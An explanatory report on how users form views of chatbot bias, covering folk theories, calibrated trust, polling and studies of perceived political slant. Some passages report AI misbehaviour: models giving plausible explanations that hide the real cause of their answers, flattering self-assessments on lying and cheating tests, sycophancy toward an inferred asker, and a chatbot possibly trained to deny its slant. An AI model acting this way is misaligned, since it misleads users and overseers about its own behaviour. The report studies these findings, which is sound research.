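Interviews show better how people's theories of chatbots lead to their opinions about chatbot bias. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, they shared their screens for an hour and talked through what they were doing. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that some worried about bias in chatbots, while others found chatbots less biased than other sources. One worried interviewee called chatbots a "black box" that might covertly promote products. Among the others, an Indian interviewee described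 them as "nothing but a library", and an American thought they could not give biased information because they "don't have an opinion". Many of the Indian interviewees used chatbots to escape the bias of mainstream media, although CNTI points out that the models were trained largely on those same media.

Only one interviewee asked how much of an answer came from each source, suggesting an even split between Fox News and CNN instead of 70% from Fox. This was a better question than most, because a chatbot can slant an answer by relying mainly on one side's sources even if it reports each one correctly. Most interviewees took links as proof of accuracy and rarely opened them.

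CNTI chose its interviewees for variety and avoids saying how common each view was, so its interviews can't show what most users believe. The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative American advocacy group, nevertheless told its readers that, according to the interviews, most AI users in both countries believe chatbots are unbiased. A small survey of 123 US users from December 2024 provides more direct evidence. In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that participants largely agreed that chatbots were fair, and that frequent users thought so more than others. This may be because using chatbots improves people's opinion of them, or because people with a low opinion of chatbots avoid them.

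How people check answers also affects what bias they find. CNTI's interviewees checked an answer mainly when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already thought, so a slant that agrees with the reader tends to go unchecked. Their most common check was to ask a second chatbot. This can catch an invented fact but is a poor test for political bias, since Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same political stances in the pretraining texts of different model families.

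### Five theories compared

The ideas in these studies fall roughly into five theories, each with its own prediction about bias. People often mix them. Someone may think of a chatbot as a search engine until it says something offensive, and then as its owner's mouthpiece.

| Theory | What it predicts about bias | Where it is right | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine or database | Answers are as neutral as the sources | Many products search the web and draw on the pages they find | The model also writes from its weights, and can misreport a page it links to |
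| Programmers' script | Any slant is deliberate and the same for everyone | Companies write system prompts and principles | Nobody wrote the particular answer, and much of the model's behaviour is a by-product of training |
| Mirror of the internet | Competing products share the slant of web text | Models' political stances resemble those in their training text | Companies select the text and then change the model by fine-tuning |
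| Mouthpiece of the owner | The slant follows the owner's politics, business or government | Owners can change answers, and some have done so | It treats accidents as intentions and exaggerates the owner's control |
| Mind with opinions | The chatbot has stable convictions and can report them | Models do have measurable tendencies | Answers change with the wording and the asker, and self-reports are poor evidence |

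The database theory is the most reassuring of the five because it suggests that bias could come only from the sources. Even if the theory were correct, it should reassure people less than it does, because the choice of sources can also introduce bias. A library can be biased through the books its staff choose to buy, and a reader cannot discover this by checking that each book is quoted correctly. Similarly, a reader who opens a chatbot's links can check whether it reported those pages accurately, but cannot see which pages it ignored.

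According to the script theory, a chatbot's answers are what its makers intended. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports a pure form of this idea from workshops where 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. This reasoning makes some sense for people who wrote the instructions and know what the chatbot is for, but users of a commercial chatbot have to guess its purpose from its answers. If they assume every answer follows a script, they will also read a purpose into accidents, such as the preference for "Love" or "Freedom" that Christian and colleagues found in two reward models.

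Of the five theories, the mirror theory best explains why products from rival companies lean the same way. It is worse at explaining answers that fine-tuning has changed, such as the verdicts on international incidents that Bladon and Bent studied. It also encourages people to think that a chatbot can only give a bland average of what people have written. Lin points out that a model learns a wide range of possible continuations, including rare ones, and that blandness usually comes from product choices such as a low temperature and a cautious system prompt.

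Lin's account of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, gives the mouthpiece theory its strongest support. DeepSeek aligned the model under constraints set by the Chinese state, and its official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Outside groups have fine-tuned or edited the weights so that the model answers such questions and keeps most of its ability. This shows the censorship was partly in the weights and partly in the app. Outsiders can't separate the two when a model's weights are secret, so they may know an answer is slanted without knowing whether the slant comes from the model or the app.

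Grok offers mixed evidence for the theory that chatbots are mouthpieces for their owners. Platformer's article *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* takes the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt as a sign that chatbots "ultimately" express what their creators tell them to, but it also notes that Grok had often contradicted its owner, Elon Musk, on immigration and transgender issues. Someone who believed the mouthpiece theory would have predicted those answers wrongly. An owner can force a particular message into a chatbot's answers, but it is much harder to make the chatbot agree with the owner about everything.

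Many people think chatbots have something like a mind. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a survey of 353 US adults in September 2025, 37% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% said it did not, and 16% were unsure. The question did not separate the assistant's intentions from the company's, so some of the 37% may have been thinking of the company's. Some interviewees in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) took flattery as an attempt to persuade them, while others insisted that the system was only predicting text.

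Experience seems to affect how people explain a chatbot's nonsensical replies. In research by Amon Rapp and colleagues, described in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), people with a computing background or long experience of chatbots treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had decided to give it and found it uncanny, so a glitch could look to them like hostility.

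### Experts have folk theories too

Lin uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, whoever gives it, and argues that researchers and policymakers use such explanations as well. In Lin's account, they usually start from something true about language models and turn it into an account of the whole system. Lin identifies six misconceptions, two of which come in opposite versions:

- A model is just autocomplete.
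- Its output is the average of the internet.
- It only repeats memorised training text.
- It remembers everything about the user, or nothing.
- Fine-tuning is a removable filter over a neutral core.
- It thinks like a human, or understands nothing at all.

Lin traces these explanations to four distinctions that people overlook: between a finished product and the model's original training task, between the range of answers a model could give and the one it gave, between information in the weights and information in the conversation or a separate store, and between being good at a task and having beliefs and aims. The second matters most for bias, because a screenshot shows only one of the answers the model could have given.

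Lin quotes the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE and two American psychology associations as evidence that professionals make these mistakes, and finds wording that fits every misconception except the one about fine-tuning. Lin reads some of this wording strictly. For example, one policy warns that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin objects that this ignores differences between products, but it is still sensible advice for someone about to paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot.

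The taxonomy is conceptual, so it does not show how common the misconceptions are. Its coverage of bias is also incomplete, because none of the six is about the motives of the system's owners, and the mouthpiece theory depends entirely on those motives.

### Why chatbot answers are harder to compare

Two people who suspect that a feed is hiding a post can check both their feeds for it. Researchers can do the same on a larger scale, as Eslami's team did with Facebook. A chatbot, however, writes a new answer each time, so two users who get different answers have no original to compare them with.

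The answers might differ for several ordinary reasons besides sampling. Small changes in a question can change the answer. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a test by Rupprecht and colleagues in which nine models were sensitive to small changes in survey questions and strongly favoured the last answer option. The company may also have changed the product between the two conversations without announcing it, as happened when an update in spring 2025 made ChatGPT much more flattering. A user who gets different answers on Monday and Tuesday may think, occasionally correctly, that somebody intervened.

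The answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three sets of political questions to six leading models and changed only what the asker said about their identity. Across 30,990 responses, the models moved towards the asker's politics, and the shifts to the right were eight times as large as the shifts to the left. Telling a model that the asker was a progressive Democrat changed little. Törnberg and Schimmel explain this by arguing that standard tests partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be testing them. A conservative who mentions their politics may therefore see less leftward slant than a published test found, and both observations could be accurate.

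A chatbot may adjust its replies to a user's identity even when the user hasn't stated it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a dashboard, built by a Harvard laboratory, that displays a chatbot's internal assumptions about a user's age, gender, class and race during a conversation. These assumptions shape the replies, but ordinary users can't see them.

Two friends can still run a reasonable comparison by starting new conversations with saved memories switched off, pasting in exactly the same question, and repeating it 20 times each. Few people will go to this trouble over an answer that annoyed them, since it is much easier to ask the chatbot whether it is biased.

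### Taking the chatbot's word for it

The MRC article that misreported the CNTI interviews also said that chatbots sometimes "admit to risky bias". Its example was Microsoft's Copilot, which was asked "Will mass AI workflow disruption threaten free speech?" and replied that the disruption could put pressure on free expression because the systems that filter and amplify speech are increasingly automated. According to MRC, the reply highlighted the danger that AI would suppress right-leaning news outlets.

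The quoted reply is about automated systems in general. It does not mention Copilot's own answers or any political side, so it cannot be an admission that Copilot is biased. The question also invited agreement that AI threatened free speech. MRC could easily have checked for this by asking Copilot in a separate conversation whether AI will strengthen free speech, and seeing whether it agreed with that too. The same article has better evidence about Google News because it counts the sources that the service actually promoted, though one can dispute how MRC labelled them.

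Grok's account of its own prompt turned out to be at least partly right. During the "white genocide" incident of May 2025, Grok told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had changed its system prompt, and gave her what it said was the text of the change. Platformer reported this but warned that chatbots make things up and that Grok in particular shouldn't be trusted here. xAI then confirmed that a change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not confirm the wording Grok had given Tufekci.

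Because the system prompt is part of its input, a model can copy from it just as it can quote the user's last message, without any insight into its own weights. It can also misquote the prompt or invent one. Grok had no such direct source for who had changed the prompt or why, and it could have been repeating guesses from people on X. Its account was a useful lead, but it had to be confirmed from another source. xAI later promised to publish Grok's prompts. Users can compare such an account with the published prompt, provided that it is the one in use.

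### How well models know their own behaviour

Slants from training are harder for a model to report than a prompt, because nothing in its input describes them. The model's explanation can still sound convincing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers showed models multiple-choice examples where the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option. When asked to explain their answers, they generally gave plausible reasons and left out the pattern. In other experiments, models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people, too, often explain their own behaviour with reasons that did not cause it.

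*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most direct test of models' self-knowledge. It covered nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. Others covered demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

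| What the prediction used | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
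| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped predict a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Its answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general, and less well than other models' answers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. For demographic bias, the correlation between self-description and behaviour was −0.11. This was one of the areas where models differed most, so accurate self-descriptions would have differed too.

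Models also described themselves too favourably. On the six sets of tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This difference did not appear in the demographic bias test. Leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest advantage.

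None of the nine sets measured political slant, but it is reasonable to extend their results to a question such as "are you biased against conservatives?" A model with any slant, or none, could either deny or admit bias. A denial is weak evidence if models tend to flatter themselves. An admission goes against that tendency, but the model may be repeating what many texts say about biased AI, or agreeing with the person asking, as models often do.

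Even a model's stated political principles can be a poor guide to its choices. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire on 75 policy questions and found that the models agreed more with left-wing politicians than with right-wing ones. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes were centrist and inconsistent across languages. Two of them voted No on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Someone who had asked these two about their principles would have expected left-wing votes rather than general opposition to change.

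Some researchers have reported more encouraging signs of introspection, the ability of a model to detect and report its own internal states. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey altered a Claude model's internal activity to represent a particular concept, and Claude sometimes detected the change. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the experiment with four open models and added a comparison in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in that case too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual without identifying its cause. The study couldn't include the Claude model Lindsey had used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic, so the result weakens the general conclusion more than it weakens his original finding.

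Training can sometimes produce accurate self-reports. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that such reports can emerge after prolonged fine-tuning on the choices, without any training in self-description. As this happened, the model's representation of its preferences moved to earlier layers of the network, where the parts that produce words could presumably use it.

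These results matter for bias because a company that wanted a slanted chatbot might well fine-tune it on slanted choices. Such a chatbot might be able to describe its slant correctly, unless the company had trained it to deny having one. Atkinson and colleagues could tell faithful from unfaithful models in their restricted setting by examining the networks themselves, but users of a commercial chatbot see only its replies.

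## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, so users have to judge in other ways how far to trust it. The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a chatbot's answer. Trustworthiness is how well the system and its makers would serve the person's goals if the person relied on them.

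Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what people intend to do, and circumstances then affect what they actually do. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on, while an office worker may distrust a chatbot but use it because the boss insists.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

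Calibration can be good on average and still be useless for a particular decision, so Lee and See add two concepts. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between tasks or systems that differ in trustworthiness. Specificity is how closely trust follows one part of a system (functional specificity) or its condition at a given moment (temporal specificity). Someone who trusts a chatbot's translations more than its legal citations has functional specificity. Temporal specificity would mean adjusting that trust after an update, which is difficult when the company does not announce it.

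### Distrust and not relying

Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, which makes distrust a mistake by definition. In ordinary speech, distrust can be deserved. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill makes this point against the common call to rebuild trust. She mentions the people who trusted too much and gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Her aim is "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy". By that standard, a campaign that raised everyone's trust in chatbots equally would achieve little.

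Distrusting something also differs from not relying on it. In an example from the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, nobody relies on a table to tell the time, but it would be strange to say that they distrust it. Hawley, a philosopher, argued that we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. The commitment can be unspoken, like a doctor's commitment to look after a patient's health.

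A person can have good reason not to rely on a biased chatbot without having reason to distrust it. Suppose a political party offers a chatbot that openly argues for the party's policies. A voter who wants a neutral summary should not rely on it, but has no reason to distrust it, because the party never promised neutrality. If a company advertised its chatbot as neutral and the chatbot gave the same answers, distrust would be reasonable.

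*Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022) describes two cases that are difficult for Hawley's definition and show why it is risky to infer trust from use. In one, a shopper is confident that an online store would deliver a present by Christmas, but buys from a local shop she wants to support. She does not rely on the online store, yet she does not distrust it. In the other, a host orders food for an important dinner and then learns that the caterers are sincere but incompetent. It is too late to change the plan, so she relies on them without trusting them. Similarly, someone who wants to support human illustrators may avoid chatbots without distrusting them, and someone with a deadline in an hour may use one without trusting it.

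Tallant also argues that distrust requires uncertainty, so someone who is sure a person will lie does not distrust that person. This seems too narrow, because most people would say they distrust a known liar. A survey respondent who is certain that chatbots lie will surely tick "do not trust at all".

It is also unclear whether a chatbot can have commitments. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* points out that a car does not wrong its owner by breaking down, but a salesman who lied about the car does. If a chatbot is like the car, then distrust in Hawley's sense is about the company, and doubts about the chatbot's answers are doubts about a product's reliability. Someone who says "I don't trust AI" may mean either or both.

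### Honesty and competence

People need to judge a chatbot's competence separately from the honesty of whoever controls it. In a 2012 BBC article, *A Point of View*, O'Neill lists honesty, reliability and competence among the things people assess before they trust someone. Lee and See similarly distinguish a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Competence is mostly a matter of performance, while honesty depends more on purpose and on whether the company tells users about it.

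A user who checks 50 answers against a good reference learns a lot about the system's competence but much less about the company's honesty, because a company that wanted to mislead people would do it where users rarely check. As O'Neill notes, the untrustworthy have to seem trustworthy, so they withhold evidence or tamper with it. An incompetent system makes mistakes where the subject is hard, regardless of who benefits, whereas a dishonest company needs the failures to benefit somebody.

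The bank chatbot that secretly steers customers towards the bank's own loans might deserve almost complete trust when it works out a monthly repayment and very little when it recommends a loan. A customer who gave it moderate trust for both would waste time redoing the arithmetic and still be too ready to accept the recommendation. Asking a second chatbot would help with the arithmetic, but the customer needs a source with no stake in the sale to check the recommendation.

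### What a lack of resolution costs

Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of a user's history questions and 65% of their tax questions, and the user asks both equally often. If the user expects it to be right 80% of the time on both subjects, that expectation is correct on average, but it is 15 percentage points too low for history and 15 too high for tax. It has no resolution because it doesn't distinguish between the two subjects.

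The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, measures how good such expectations are. For each answer, take the probability that the user gave to its being right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. If the chatbot is right with probability p and the user expects f, then:

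expected score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true rate, since they still can't tell which answers are wrong. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for expecting the wrong rate.

| What the user expects | History (95% right) | Tax (65% right) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for both | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
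| 95% for history, 65% for tax | 0.0475 | 0.2275 | 0.1375 |
| 75% for history, 45% for tax | 0.0875 | 0.2675 | 0.1775 |

The user who expects 80% accuracy on both tasks scores 0.16, and one who knows both rates scores 0.1375. The difference is 0.0225, or 0.15 squared, because the first user's estimate is off by 15 percentage points on each task. Weather forecasters would call this user calibrated, because the chatbot is right on 80% of the answers the user gives an 80% chance of being right. But the user's trust is not calibrated in the sense relevant here, because it does not match the chatbot's trustworthiness on either task.

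The user in the last row knows that the chatbot is better at history, but trusts it 20 points too little on both subjects. This user has good resolution and the worst score. Their problem is easier to fix because they only need to trust the chatbot more overall, while the 80% user has to find out which subject the chatbot is weaker at.

A gap of 0.0225 can matter when the user has to decide which answers to check. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs £10, and that checking an answer costs £1 and always reveals a mistake. The 80% user expects to lose £2 on each unchecked answer, so checks everything and spends £100 per 100 questions. The user who knows both rates checks only the 50 tax answers, for £50, and loses £25 to mistakes in history, for a total of £75. If a check costs £3 instead, the 80% user checks nothing and loses £200 to mistakes, while the better-informed user still checks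 the tax answers and loses £175 in total. The flat 80% expectation therefore leads to too many checks when they are fairly cheap and too few when they are expensive. At 20p a check, resolution saves no money because both users should check everything.

### What questionnaires measure

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular one in 2000. It has 12 statements about automation and places trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. In the failure videos, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

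Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale did. The two scales had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but weaker than one would expect if distrust were simply the opposite of trust. Some of the separation may come from the wording, since the trust statements are all positive and the distrust statements all negative, and people often answer negative statements a little differently. The two-scale version also failed one of the study's own tests of fit. Even so, a researcher who reports only a single score may miss that someone is both impressed by a system and afraid of it.

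Neither version of the questionnaire measures calibration. A trust score of five out of seven can't be compared with an accuracy of 80%, because the two have no common unit. Researchers can check whether scores go up for better systems, as they did in this study, but a user deciding whether to trust a chatbot on history or tax questions gets no clue as obvious as an answer that the sky is brown. Trust ratings can also rise for poor reasons, as they did after Tolsdorf and colleagues had participants briefly search for problems.

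People with a high general level of trust can still be discerning. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs further study.

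### What people accept and what they check

Researchers can also observe what people do with advice. Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance, and rejecting a right one counts as underreliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Next to each question was a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could consult any other source.

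People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Over all six questions, these effects cancelled out, as one would expect if people differed in how much they trusted the chatbot but had little idea when to trust it.

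Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants brought to the study, but they measured it after the questions. Catching the chatbot in a mistake may have lowered participants' trust ratings, which could explain some of the effect. The error rate was also artificial, because the researchers chose questions that tend to confuse chatbots and made half of the answers wrong. Accepting every answer is a bad policy under those conditions, but it is sensible for low-stakes questions to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. One of the answers counted as wrong was also defensible. It said that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000, rather than 2009, and Estonia did give internet access a legal basis in 2000.

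People may agree with a chatbot without relying on it, because they already knew the answer or found it elsewhere. To account for this, some researchers record people's answers before showing them the advice, then count how many people change their answers.

How often people accept a system's answers can also change while its accuracy stays the same. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that provided the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it. Warmth probably made people more agreeable in general, because the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues, however, stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers.

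The third kind of evidence is whether people check a chatbot's answers. The study improved on earlier ones by using a browser extension to record which pages participants opened, rather than relying on their memories. Eighty-two people looked at sources other than AI for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it, but people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere.

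Asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people had looked at non-AI sources for some questions and not for others. Some of the rest may have used other AI tools selectively, or found all six questions hard enough to check.

A record of checking doesn't show whether people learned anything from it. The extension recorded that a page was open but not what the person read there, and visiting more non-AI pages did not predict more correct answers. People who consulted other AI tools scored higher, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more, so the higher scores may be due to the kind of person who uses several AI tools. Most people who started the survey also dropped out because of the extension, and those who accept tracking software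 from strangers may be more trusting than average.

### Why use and distrust can rise together

National polls use much vaguer questions than these experiments, and their results in the United States seem contradictory because both chatbot use and distrust of AI have risen. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. In a CNN poll, 69% trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, finds that the share of adults who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

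Trust has fallen less dramatically than Laughlin's headings suggest. The nearly two thirds of Americans counted as distrusting AI include the 27% who said they trust it "a little", which may be the right amount for many tasks. Morning Consult also tracks net trust in ten AI brands, meaning the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, still above its starting level. Individual brands varied, and Grok's maker xAI lost 5.5 points in a year. On average, 58% of people had no opinion of a brand.

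The published figures don't show whether the people who distrust AI are the same people who use chatbots, so they can't establish that inconsistency explains the pattern. The 36% who do not trust AI at all and the 49% who use chatbots add up to 85%, so the two groups need not overlap. At least 12% of adults must both use chatbots and be among the 63% who trust AI a little or not at all, but a person who trusts AI a little and sometimes uses it is not being inconsistent. In Yazan and colleagues' sample, more frequent users trusted chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33). Use could therefore be growing mainly among people who trust AI, while those who avoid it grow more distrustful. Some reluctant users may also have little choice, since 38% of chatbot users told Pew that they used them for work.

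Another explanation is that people use chatbots for things that don't matter much. This would be sensible, because harmless mistakes aren't worth checking for. In Morning Consult's poll, the most popular view, at 29%, was that AI can be trusted "for only select tasks", which is close to a definition of resolution. Many of the uses in the Pew survey are fairly harmless. For example, 25% of users turned to chatbots for fun and 24% to make or edit images.

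But use is growing for more serious purposes too. According to ABC News, a poll by the health research group KFF found that 29% of Americans used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports from another Pew survey that the share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year. Among those who ever get news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

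A question about a cold is less risky than one about chest pain, and people who expect mistakes may be careful. In the KFF poll, 56% of those who used AI for health information were confident that they could tell what was true. That confidence may be misplaced, since Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. Low stakes can explain much of chatbot use, but not the growth in its use for health and news.

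The polls best fit the explanation that much of the distrust is about companies, not answers. CNN asked about how companies treat their users, and Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing". Both questions are about commitment in Hawley's sense. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, people gave themselves a net score of +16 and AI companies −14. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 31% agreed that the companies make information easier to access. Someone can think a company is greedy and still think its chatbot is good at fixing spreadsheets.

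Differences between groups also suggest that trust depends on more than the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Net trust in AI brands among Democrats fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Both groups have access to the same chatbots, so a decline in the quality of answers is an unlikely cause. ChatGPT's net trust was 80.4 in Nigeria and 3.0 in Canada. Its accuracy may differ between countries because people use it in different languages and for different tasks, but it is unlikely to differ that much. People in different countries may also answer survey questions differently.

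The evidence is weaker for the rise from 27% to 36%, because that question only asked how much people trust AI. Some respondents may have been thinking of wrong answers, and others of deepfakes or their jobs. Pollsters could separate these attitudes by asking people how many of ten chatbot answers about tax they would expect to be right and, separately, whether they think the company would slant the answers if it could profit. Researchers could check the first reply against the chatbot's measured accuracy, but they would need evidence about the company to check the second.

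## Perceived bias compared with measured bias

A user who calls a chatbot biased may mean that it favours a political side, departs from the truth, or treats a group of people unfairly. An answer can have one of these faults without the others, so a user who sees bias and a researcher who finds none may be talking about different things.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall recounts that in February 2024 Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeted memes had harmed society more, and left each person to decide. The reply took no side, but it got an easy question wrong. An answer can also favour a side without containing a false statement. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a model from Alibaba that called for an end to the death penalty because executions give people no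 second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. In a story that Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) collected for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, ChatGPT wrote that "the binary constraints of appropriate clothing" clashed with a character's non-binary identity. The sentence supports no party and makes no factual claim to check, but a non-binary reader may still find it demeaning.

| Complaint | Standard of neutrality | Evidence that would support it |
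|---|---|---|
| The answer favours a side | Equally good treatment of both sides' arguments, or equal help with mirror-image requests | Many answers to questions on which both sides hold a serious position |
| The answer departs from the truth | The best available evidence, whichever side it helps | A check against reliable sources |
| The answer treats a group unfairly | The same quality and respect when only the group changes | Many answers to prompts that differ only in the group they name |

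These standards can conflict. If neutrality means taking a position midway between two parties, the neutral position changes whenever either party's does. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of tariffs. Most Republicans used to cite the evidence that tariffs do harm, but a chatbot that cites it today sounds left-wing. Under a standard of truth, the chatbot's answer wouldn't depend on what either party believes. That standard helps less with the death penalty, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which values matter most.

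Published figures sometimes combine bias with other complaints. In May 2026, Forum AI released a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that used more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection", and nearly 36% contained a factual error. So more than half of the election answers failed without containing a factual error, but the combined figure doesn't show how many of those were slanted and how many relied on poor sources.

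### How Americans rate political answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) ran the largest study of the first complaint. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans and asked which way each answer leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 judgements in total, an average of 18 per person.

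On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. One widely used model leaned left on 24. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. According to Harrison, the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's average ratings were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Musk's company xAI, which advertises its models as unbiased, had the second most left-leaning ratings.

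The researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025 with newer models. This time the raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of the five major models and Gemini the only one without a noticeable slant. Since the raters did not know which model was Grok, they could not have been judging it by its owner. They rated an answer about the death penalty from Amazon's Nova as leaning fairly far to the right, so they were not calling everything left-wing.

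Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. Raters, especially Republicans, then saw less slant. Raters also thought the answers were better and said they would be more likely to use the model. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", so some of the improvement could come from tone. A model can add "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided argument. But the neutral answers could also differ in substance. For example, a Google model's answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both positions.

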